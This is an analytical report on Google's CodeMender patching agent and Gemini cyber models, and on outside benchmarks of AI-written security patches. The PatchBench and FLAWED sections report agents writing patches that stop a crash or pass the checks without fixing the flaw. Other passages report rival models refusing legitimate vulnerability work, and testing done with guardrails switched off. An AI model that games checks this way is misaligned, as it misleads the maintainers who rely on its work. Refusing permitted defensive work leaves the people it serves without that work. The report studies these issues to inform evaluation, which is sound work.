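The announcement also mentions projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. The agent's ability to navigate a program that large is a real achievement, but the patch itself may be only a few lines long.

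Outsiders can identify very few of the 72 patches. libwebp is the only project Google named, and Google has not said whether the annotations there count as fixes. If each annotation change counts as a separate fix, libwebp's log contains at least 18 by the end of August, a quarter of the total. None of them repaired a known vulnerability. James Zern, the libwebp developer who merged them, is also credited in the CodeMender announcement. He was well placed to judge the code, but his approval is not the independent acceptance that "upstreamed" suggests.

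Google also did not report how many of the fixes addressed exploitable flaws. A "security fix" can address a serious overflow or a nuisance crash, or it can be a precaution like the annotations. The only CVE number in the announcement is for the libwebp flaw, which developers had fixed two years earlier without CodeMender.

It is also unclear how many of the patched flaws CodeMender found itself. SiliconANGLE said the agent both detects and repairs vulnerable code, but Popa and Flynn credit Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz with showing that AI could find new flaws, and describe CodeMender's work as patching new vulnerabilities and rewriting existing code. The 72 fixes are therefore evidence about repair and should not be added to Big Sleep's discoveries, since some may well fix flaws that Big Sleep or OSS-Fuzz had found.

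Even if every fix was important, the total is small compared with the backlog. Zheng and colleagues cite about 1,500 unresolved bugs in the Linux kernel from a single automated testing system. At CodeMender's early rate of 12 accepted fixes a month, clearing them would take more than ten years. The comparison is a little unfair to a research project in its first six months, and Google wrote that it was deliberately moving slowly to ensure quality. Still, the 72 fixes can't by themselves support the claim of a decisive advantage.

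Google could answer most of these questions by publishing a list of the 72 changes. The fixes are already in public code, and a list would give attackers little extra help now that more than a year has passed.

### The papers Google promised

Popa and Flynn wrote in October 2025 that they intended to publish technical papers and reports "in the coming months". Fourteen months later, no technical paper about CodeMender seems to have appeared. De Wachter and colleagues cited the original blog post for CodeMender in November 2026, but they could cite system descriptions for several systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, including Team Atlanta's Atlantis and the open source Buttercup.

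A paper could show which parts of CodeMender matter by reporting how many more bad patches get through when the reviewing model or the SMT solver is removed. Glazunov and Brand ran a similar test on Naptime, comparing the same model with and without their tools. Without such a test, outsiders can't tell whether the elaborate checking makes the patches good or whether the Deep Think models would have written nearly the same patches with only a debugger and a code browser.

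It could also separate patches that stop a crash from patches that fix the flaw. Zheng and colleagues tested CodeMechanic and two rival agents on 101 real bugs. With up to five attempts per bug, CodeMechanic produced 13% more patches that stopped the crash than its best rival. The researchers also read the patches by hand and counted those that did the same thing as the developers' own repairs. CodeMechanic produced 3.4 times as many of these as one rival and 4.3 times as many as the other. Two agents can therefore look almost equal when judged by crashes alone, even though one writes far more correct patches.

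## CodeMender in wider use and outside tests of AI-written patches

In July 2026, Google made CodeMender available well beyond the projects that had received its first 72 fixes. Google Cloud customers can now run the agent on their own code, and open source projects that use OSS-Fuzz can receive a proposed fix along with a crash report. In both cases, someone still has to decide whether the patch is right. Outside researchers have since tested similar agents and found that many of their patches stopped a crash without properly fixing the flaw.

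### Patches from OSS-Fuzz

When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety bug in a C or C++ project, it sends CodeMender the crash details and the relevant source code. The agent explores several possible causes in parallel before it writes a patch, according to Kilian and Ingram. It then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input, and still passes its functional tests. During the current beta, a Google engineer also reviews each patch before the maintainers see it.

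Starting from a fuzzer's crash avoids most false alarms but also limits CodeMender to repairing bugs that fuzzers can find. Kilian and Ingram argue that continuously scanning large projects with the best AI models would be too expensive for most maintainers.

Google seems to have learned from the FFmpeg dispute. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Other eligible projects get patches unless they opt out. This default seems reasonable, since each patch comes with a bug report that the project would have received anyway.

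Google calls the engineers' review temporary. Once it ends, maintainers will be the first people to read each patch, so the number of patches the engineers reject now matters. Google doesn't seem to have published that number, or how many patches maintainers have accepted since July. Public reactions from maintainers are also hard to find, perhaps partly because reports of unfixed vulnerabilities are private.

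Others have released some figures. The security company Trail of Bits works on Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to repair open source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that projects had merged 37 of its patches by 22 June 2026. That count includes new tests and features as well as security fixes, and it excludes rejected patches. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports that an agent called AutoCodeRover wrote plausible patches for 61% to 72% of a set of old OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities. In this field, "plausible" usually means only that a patch passes the available tests.

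### The Google Cloud product

The commercial version of CodeMender has separate commands to find, verify and fix vulnerabilities. To find them, a model scans the customer's code, or the customer imports a list from another scanner. To verify them, CodeMender builds the program and tries to exploit each suspected flaw. To fix them, it writes and tests a patch.

The part of CodeMender that decides what to do runs on Google's servers. A client on the customer's machine reads files, compiles the code and runs the exploits, optionally in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. The client sends Google only the code the agent needs, which Google Cloud says it keeps for up to seven days. CodeMender can't apply a patch without a developer's approval.

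The exploit step is the main addition to the research version, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it. It should spare developers many false alarms and help them decide which flaws to fix first. But the claim in Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* that an exploit will "definitively prove exploitability" is too strong. An exploit that works in a sandbox may fail against the customer's real system, for instance because the vulnerable feature is switched off there.

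Ordinary customers also get a weaker version of this step. The standard versions of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon may refuse to write or test an exploit. If they do, CodeMender retries with a specialised security model if the customer has access to one through the Fairwind Program, or with the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash if not. Google Cloud recommends a specialised model for verification.

According to its documentation, CodeMender "doesn't publish formal per-language evaluations", and its default languages, which include C, Java, Python and PHP, have the most benchmark coverage. So Google evidently has test results, but customers have little evidence for judging how well the tool works. A company with a large Java codebase, for example, can't find out whether CodeMender works as well on Java as on C.

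### Why findings need checking

Google argues for verification most clearly in its account of Mantis, a separate harness for finding vulnerabilities. A harness is the set of tools, prompts and control logic that turns a model into an agent. Betz and Shah (2026), in *How Google Cloud Security uses AI internally*, write that naive AI scanning often reports bugs that don't exist and has "true-positive rates under 7%", meaning that fewer than 7% of the reported flaws are real.

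Of 100 such reports, at most six describe a real flaw. Chrome's security team used to need roughly five to 30 minutes to check each report. At that rate, checking 100 would take about 8 to 50 hours. If six are real, that is between 80 minutes and 8 hours for each real flaw, not counting the time to fix it.

Now suppose a sandbox test confirms five of the six real flaws and wrongly confirms one of the 94 false ones. The developer receives six reports, five of them real, and can sort them in half an hour to three hours, but never hears about the sixth real flaw. These rates are invented for illustration because Google has not published Mantis's actual rates.

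Mantis runs this kind of test late in the process. One agent first studies the code's structure and plans where to look, and others examine those places in detail. Further agents merge duplicate findings and look for errors in those that remain. According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), users can write rules for rejecting likely false alarms, but Google warns that overly broad rules would also hide real flaws.

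In its public code repository, *Mantis Skills*, Google warns that failing to reproduce a bug in the sandbox doesn't prove the report false, and that reproducing it doesn't guarantee the bug is exploitable everywhere. Google tells users to have a security expert check every finding before reporting it. This is better guidance than CodeMender's marketing, which promises definitive proof.

Betz and Shah don't explain how they arrived at 7%, and they have an interest in making simple scanning look bad. Still, the figure is believable. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six open source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the findings became reports, though some of the others may have been duplicates rather than mistakes.

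### How a patch can pass its tests and still fail

Checking a patch is harder than checking a reported flaw. One working exploit is enough to show that a flaw is real, but a good patch has to block every way of exploiting it without changing the rest of the program's behaviour.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written patch that fails on both counts. The patch was meant to fix a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a single array. In one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still handled them as an array, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's address and read the wrong memory.

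mruby's developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the place where the program had crashed, to make sure that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but the patch had several problems:

- It protected only one path. The reported crash came from assigning to part of a string, and a similar assignment to part of an array could still crash mruby.
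- It guarded the symptom, because the compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly.
- It let the program give wrong answers. If the first argument happened to be an array, mruby passed the check, mistook that array for the whole list of arguments and carried on without any error.

Agents can also stop a crash by removing a feature users need. The AI system Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Other patches reject valid inputs along with the malicious ones.

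People write incomplete fixes too. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place files outside the folder chosen for them. In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. But "/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f" begins with "/tmp/x/target", so an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way. The developers took more than nine years to close this gap.

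Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes a patch that blocks a known exploit and another immediately attacks the patched program to look for such gaps. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs, and the first agent then had to block that one too. The final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes stop, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

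The gain is modest, but it shows a practical way to test patches more thoroughly. CodeMender's verification step already tries to write exploits, so Google could run it on the finished patch too. Google's public descriptions don't make clear whether CodeMender looks for a new exploit at that stage or only reruns the old one.

### Grading patches on more than one crash

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to measure how often agents write these misleading patches. It contains 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. For each task, the agent gets the source code, a crash report and an input that triggers the crash. CodeMender works with very similar information in OSS-Fuzz.

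The researchers first examined an older benchmark, SEC-bench, where OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model passed 97.3% of 300 tasks. They found two reasons to distrust such scores. Across three agents, about a quarter of the patches closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which the models may have memorised during training. SEC-bench also counted a patch as correct if it stopped a single crash.

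To make memorisation less useful, the researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. They chose only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions running when the program crashed, so an agent can't find where to make the fix just by reading the crash report.

They also tested each patch more thoroughly. Fuzzing produced variants of the crashing input, typically a few dozen for each flaw, as well as harmless inputs. To count as correct, a patch had to stop every crash, pass the project's own tests, and, on the harmless inputs, give the same output as a version with a carefully checked fix. The table shows the results for nine of the 11 combinations of harness and model.

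| Harness | Model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | Both of the above | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
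| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 combinations, agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any combination. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task for three leading combinations increased their success rates by only one or two percentage points.

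Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test. The most common mistake, which accounted for 41 of them, was a local check near the crash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where it overflowed, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays.

Without the comparison of outputs on harmless inputs, the average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none properly fixed the flaw. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the underlying problem in place.

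PatchBench shows that wrong patches can pass all the automatic checks that Kilian and Ingram list for OSS-Fuzz, which test whether a patch compiles, stops the original crash and passes the project's functional tests. CodeMender can also use fuzzing and differential testing, which could catch many of the wrong patches that pass those checks. But differential testing is harder in practice than in a benchmark because there is no correct version to compare with, and comparing with the vulnerable version can't show which behaviour a correct fix should change.

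Success rates on PatchBench are probably lower than an agent would achieve on a typical crash. PatchBench consists entirely of crashes that developers fixed outside the functions in the crash report, which was true of only 92 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench.

### Six complex vulnerabilities

The password manager company 1Password ran a smaller but even more demanding test called FLAWED, described in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The test used six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. They included "Copy Fail" in the Linux kernel and flaws in two Google products, Chrome and Gemini CLI. Each official fix involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

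The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways of working, from a single attempt to free exploration, with nine prompts for each vulnerability. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 540 patches per model for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

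1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* adds the figures for new vulnerabilities:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
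| Did not fix the flaw | 49.4% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to fix this by neutralising certain characters in the text, but an attacker may find characters that the patch doesn't cover. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

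Carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. This matters for CodeMender's customers because they can import findings from other scanners. If a scanner correctly reports a flaw but misidentifies the cause, the patch may well be worse than if CodeMender had worked out the cause itself.

An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Opus. At a success rate of 26%, a clean fix would cost around $10, which is very little for a serious vulnerability. But for these flaws, an expert has to work out which of about four patches is the clean one, and the expert's time costs far more than the patches.

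These results don't give a general success rate for AI patching, because the thousands of attempts covered only six flaws and the results varied widely between them. The two models also did most of the grading. Each patch's grade was the average of one grade from the model that wrote it and one from the other model, and people examined disagreements. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its set-up may have held the agents back, and it has published all the patches so that others can check the grades.

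TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying that an unreviewed AI patch is "a net-negative by a considerable margin". That seems right for complex flaws like the ones they tested, where about half the patches didn't work and might give developers false confidence. It is much less clear for simple bugs. For now, Google keeps a person in the process in both OSS-Fuzz and its commercial product.

### DARPA's public contest

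In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on software containing 63 planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of those they found. These are combined totals, so no single system necessarily did as well.

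Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal a year earlier, so the field was improving quickly.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. They patched 11, all in Java code, and none of the six in C, CyberScoop reported. So a good score on planted flaws may not carry over to real ones, though six is a very small sample.

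Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the competition awarded up to six points for a patch but at most two for an input that triggered a flaw. The penalty for inaccurate submissions was small, and a system that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only 6% of its points there. Volunteers who had to read all those patches would probably tolerate fewer errors.

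Only 31.7% of the patches from Theori, the company behind RoboDuck, were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. The penalty dropped Theori from second place to third. Another team got 23.3% of its patches right, while most teams got more than 75% right.

The final ranking is a poor guide to which system writes the best patches. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for Trail of Bits's Buttercup, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Several systems stalled or crashed partway through, in two cases probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

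Automatic scoring also missed some bad patches. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of patches by Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code that had passed every automatic check. The analysis found that 16% to 38% of them were still wrong.

### How far the results apply to CodeMender

None of these tests included CodeMender. Google supported DARPA's contest with technical help and $50,000 in AI credits for each team, but did not compete. FLAWED used only models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

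PatchBench comes closest, because it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which CodeMender offered when it opened to customers in July, with 3.5 Flash as the default. In PatchBench, the models ran inside OpenHands, a general-purpose open source harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed every check in 44.1% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.5%.

Google says CodeMender's harness gives better results than a model alone. PatchBench suggests that a good harness can help, but perhaps not much. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of tasks in Claude Code and 47.9% in OpenHands, while GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in Codex and OpenHands. A harness can also worsen results, as the same GPT model solved only 29.6% of tasks in RoboDuck, which Theori built specifically to find and repair vulnerabilities.

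Shen and colleagues blame some of Atlantis's weakness on fixed procedures that compensated for earlier models' poor planning but now hinder better models. CodeMender also dates from 2025, so it could have the same problem, although Google says DeepMind continuously updates CodeMender's harness.

The models have also improved. In OpenHands, the success rate rose from 42.3% with GPT-5 to 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. CodeMender now uses Gemini 3.8 Flash by default, and customers can choose Gemini 4 models, so it would probably do better today than the Gemini results in PatchBench suggest. The kinds of mistake are more likely to apply to CodeMender than the exact rates are, because agents from all three model families often blocked the symptom instead of fixing the cause.

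Testing CodeMender directly would be cheap. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 testing all 11 combinations, or roughly $590 each. Their benchmark is public, so Google could run CodeMender on the same 213 tasks and publish every patch, including the failures.

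## Google's cyber models and the tests behind them

CodeMender originally ran on Google's long-reasoning Deep Think models. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google introduced in July 2026, is a small, cheap model with extra training in finding, confirming and patching vulnerabilities. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, followed on 2 September. Both models run inside CodeMender, and Google gives them only to vetted defenders. Google has published many test results for them, but its own staff designed or ran most of the tests.

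### Why Google chose a small model

A large program can take far more paths through its code than a model can examine in one attempt. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) argue that a single call to a large, expensive model can therefore become a bottleneck, and that many calls to a cheap model cover more of the code. CodeMender starts several 3.5 Flash Cyber agents and merges their findings into one report. A low price also lets a company scan its code often, such as after every change.

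Google doesn't seem to have published prices for the Cyber models, but the price of the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash gives an idea of the savings. Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists an introductory price of $3.75 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If both models wrote equally long answers, six or seven calls to Google's would cost about as much as one to Anthropic's, falling to about three calls when Google's price doubles in January 2027. The real saving is probably smaller, because Google says 3.8 Flash sometimes uses more tokens to get a better result.

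The argument for many cheap calls holds under certain conditions. If a small model finds a particular flaw in one attempt out of ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of finding it. More attempts won't help if the flaw is beyond the model's ability, and they add little if the model keeps looking in the same places. Popa and Flynn acknowledge that basic models can get stuck finding the same issue repeatedly, but they report that 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new code paths and vulnerabilities as they increased the number of calls.

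Repeated attempts also require an easy way to recognise a good answer. A crash is a good sign of a memory-safety bug. Patches are harder to check, which may be why raising the spending limit fivefold barely improved results on PatchBench.

### CyberGym and the five calls

Google's most prominent result is on *CyberGym* (2025), a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main version, an agent receives a project's source code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The best agents managed this about 20% of the time in 2025. Agentpedia transcribed the scores from Google's September 2026 chart:

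| Model | Developer | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Google | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | 85.6% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | 77.5% |

The chart shows that Google's small model is among the leaders, but the chart can't establish which model is best. In July, Google took its rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements, so each company may have used a different harness and budget. The gap between first and second place is about nine tasks, if both companies used the full set.

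The scores are pass@1, so an agent may submit only one final answer per task. In July, however, CodeMender could call 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times before submitting that answer. If the calls were independent and CodeMender always recognised a success, a model that solved 26% of tasks per call would reach 77.5% with five. The true rate per call must be well above 26%, because some tasks are hard on every attempt. Still, the score measures CodeMender and the model together, and a rival's model might also gain from five calls. The set-up is fair for a customer who will use the whole system, as long as the price of all five calls is counted. Google did not say in its September announcement how many calls 3.8 Flash Cyber made.

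Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* presents the September result as "autonomous vulnerability discovery". That label is generous if Google used the main version of the test, which gives the agent a description of the flaw, so it already knows roughly what to look for. The skill does seem to carry over to real discovery, since work with CyberGym also uncovered 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches.

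Training may have helped too. Popa and Flynn write that Google drew on more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results and a database of over 700,000 open source vulnerabilities to find good examples for its models. CyberGym's flaws also come from OSS-Fuzz, and Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google kept them out of the training data. The flaws are public, so rivals could have trained on them as well.

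### Tests on Google's own code

Google ran three further tests of 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, mostly on its own software. The Big Sleep team built the first from critical, hard-to-find vulnerabilities in very complex programs such as Chrome and Safari. With its safety guardrails switched off, 3.5 Flash Cyber clearly beat the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The Big Sleep team is well placed to choose difficult flaws, but only Google knows what the tasks were. (Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* mistakenly credits the team with CyberGym, which academic researchers built.)

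The second test used the system that scans new changes to Chrome's code. Nobody had publicly disclosed the vulnerabilities in this test, so no model could have memorised them, which is an advantage over CyberGym. 3.5 Flash Cyber again did much better than 3.5 Flash. However, nobody outside Google can check the test, because the vulnerabilities are secret.

In the third test, Google gave three models the same number of calls to search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ten of the 55 issues appeared only in 3.5 Flash Cyber's results.

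The V8 result suggests that the security training helped modestly. With it, 3.5 Flash Cyber found eight more issues than the ordinary Flash model, an increase of 17%. The ordinary model had already found 11 more than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so more than half of the lead over Opus did not come from the extra training. Google argues that a cheap model finds more for the same money, but it gave the models equal numbers of calls. This was a harder test for 3.5 Flash Cyber, which could have made many more calls than Opus on an equal budget. Google did not say how many of the issues were serious.

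Google's models may have an advantage on this code. Popa and Flynn write that the models learn to read through large projects such as Chromium, the open source project that Chrome is built on and that includes V8. This training is sensible for securing Chrome, but it makes the results a weaker guide to how the models would do on a hospital's or a bank's software.

A later internal test was broader. It covered complex programs in 20 programming languages, and Android Authority gives the success rates:

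| Model | Share of vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 46.6% |

The general-purpose 3.7 Flash did much better than 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model Google had released only about three weeks earlier. General models seem to be getting better at security work so quickly that specialised training gives a model only a brief lead.

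All of these tests counted successes. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had not published how often the July model raised false alarms, how many of its patches developers accepted, or how often those patches broke something else. A model that finds 71% of a program's flaws is very useful if half its reports are right, but much less useful if only 7% are, which is the upper limit Google gives for naive scanning.

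The same gap affects a result from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. Google reports that on Wiz's own penetration tests, which look for ways to break into a system, 3.8 Flash Cyber had 7.5% to 9.7% higher recall than other leading models, at less than half the cost. Recall is the share of existing flaws that a model finds, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### The rivals that refused

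Opus 4.6 was an old model by July 2026, but Google used it in the Chrome test because competitors' newer models refused the task. Their developers had added safeguards that block this kind of security work. Popa and Flynn disclose this beside the chart, but the comparison still shows almost nothing about how good competitors' best models were at the time.

The comparison was also uneven because Google tested its own model without guardrails. A fair comparison would use the less restricted versions of rival models, which OpenAI and Anthropic also give to approved users. Google could have asked for access or had an outside laboratory run the test. Refusals are still a drawback for a developer with only ordinary access, since a model can't find flaws in code it refuses to examine.

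*CyberBench* (2026) shows how strongly refusals can affect a score. Vals AI, a company that tests models, built it from OSS-Fuzz bugs more recent than CyberGym's. In 60 tasks, an agent has to crash a program without a description of the flaw. In another 56, it has to write a patch that stops the crash and makes the program behave like the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs. All models use the same simple harness, and a refusal counts as a failure.

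Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% in an entry marked "CVP", probably a version with fewer restrictions. Google's ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 43.75%. If Vals AI gives the two halves of the test equal weight, as it appears to, a model that patched 49 of the 56 flaws and failed all 60 of the other tasks would score exactly 43.75%. Refusals would explain such a pattern much better than a lack of ability.

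### Claims about patches

Google also entered 3.8 Flash Cyber in CWE-bench, a patching test run by an outside company, Collinear AI (2026). Collinear launched the benchmark on 2 September, the day Google released the model. It has 100 tasks covering 54 types of weakness, and Collinear keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

The tasks put known kinds of vulnerability into familiar open source programs, with changes so that a memorised fix is not enough. In one task, the program failed to cancel login tokens properly. Three of four leading agents repaired the places named in the public description but missed one that Collinear had added, so they earned no credit.

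3.8 Flash Cyber solved 47.2% of the tasks, against 47.8% for what Google calls "a leading frontier model". This was presumably Claude Fable 5, which Collinear lists in first place with 47%. The difference is less than one task, so the two were effectively tied. Collinear confirms that no other model in its test was both cheaper and better than Google's. Collinear sells training data and practice environments to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in the field, but nothing suggests that it favoured Google.

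The difference was much larger inside Google, which reports that Chrome's security team got "2.6 times more correct patches" for the browser's vulnerabilities from 3.8 Flash Cyber than from the best commercial models. Google has not said how many flaws the team used, which models it compared, or how it decided that a patch was correct. If every model worked on the same flaws, the rivals can't have fixed more than about 38% of them, because 2.6 times a larger share would exceed 100%.

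That lead is hard to reconcile with a tie on CWE-bench. Google's model may be better adapted to Chrome's code, CodeMender may have helped it, or the rivals may have refused some of the tasks, as they did in July. The first two would be real advantages for the Chrome team, but only CodeMender would help a customer with different software. If refusals account for much of the difference, the figure mainly measures the rivals' safeguards.

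The same doubt applies more strongly to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the Chrome team reported that Carbon was more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another laboratory's large model. If this means more than ten times as many good fixes for the same flaws, the other model succeeded on fewer than one in ten. Leading models from other companies were solving around two thirds of CWE-bench by then.

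### Gemini 4's scores

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presents Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google DeepMind lists its scores beside those of the earlier Gemini 4 Argon and three competitors:

| Test | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | not given | not given |
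| ExploitGym | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | not given |
| CWE-bench | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |

SEC-bench Pro contains 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine. As in CyberGym, the agent starts with information about a specific flaw and must write an input that triggers it, but these programs are among the hardest to attack. In the benchmark's original tests, earlier in 2026, the best agent solved 58%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can go further and turn a vulnerability into a working exploit.

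Carbon's 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro is impressive, but Google's table compares it with only one competitor, GPT-6 Astra, which beat Argon. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reports Google's claim that Carbon beats rivals on vulnerability benchmarks, but the SEC-bench Pro comparison includes no Anthropic models. For a later model, Gemini 4 Neon, Google reported 90.5%, against 88.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, but gave no score for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Google's ExploitGym comparison also omits Anthropic's Mythos models, even though Anthropic had worked with the benchmark's creators to measure Mythos Preview.

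On CWE-bench, Carbon's lead over Argon and Astra is three tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance. The progress over time is much clearer, since the best model solved less than half of the tasks in early September and Carbon solved 71% eight weeks later. Some of this gain may come from developers training on similar problems, which Collinear partly intended. Its chief executive said the company built the test to speed up progress in the field.

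Google ran Carbon's external evaluations without guardrails, according to Pogorelec, so ordinary customers may not get the same performance. In Google's internal tests, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. That could reduce false alarms, although Google did not report the effect on vulnerability reports.

The best outside evidence about any of these models is Argon's result on CyberBench, where Vals AI ranked it third of 48 entries in early November, with a score of 77.9%. The result confirms that Argon is among the leading models for such work, even in a harness that Google did not design. But Argon cost $5.11 per task, more than any other model in the top ten and about 39 times as much as OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, which scored 76.3% at 13 cents per task.

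Luna's result supports Google's case for small models better than most of Google's own tests do. It also shows that Google is not the only company with such models. Vals AI has not ranked Carbon or either Flash Cyber model.

### Which results others can repeat

| Test | Who built it | Who ran it on Google's models | Whether outsiders can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Academic researchers | Google | Yes, if they have access to the model |
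| SEC-bench Pro | Researchers outside Google | Apparently Google | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| ExploitGym | Academic researchers | Apparently Google | Perhaps, with its creators' help |
| CWE-bench | An outside company | The same company | No, the tasks are private |
| CyberBench | An outside company | The same company, on Argon but not Carbon | No, the tasks are private |
| Wiz's penetration tests | A Google subsidiary | The same subsidiary | No |
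| Big Sleep evaluation, Chrome scanning, V8 search, 20-language test, Chrome patches | Google | Google | No |

Private tasks are an acceptable drawback in a test that models can't memorise, as long as someone without a stake in the result runs it. CWE-bench and CyberBench meet that standard reasonably well. The main obstacle with the public benchmarks is access to the models. Researchers outside Google's programme can't run the Flash Cyber models, and the ordinary versions may refuse the tasks.

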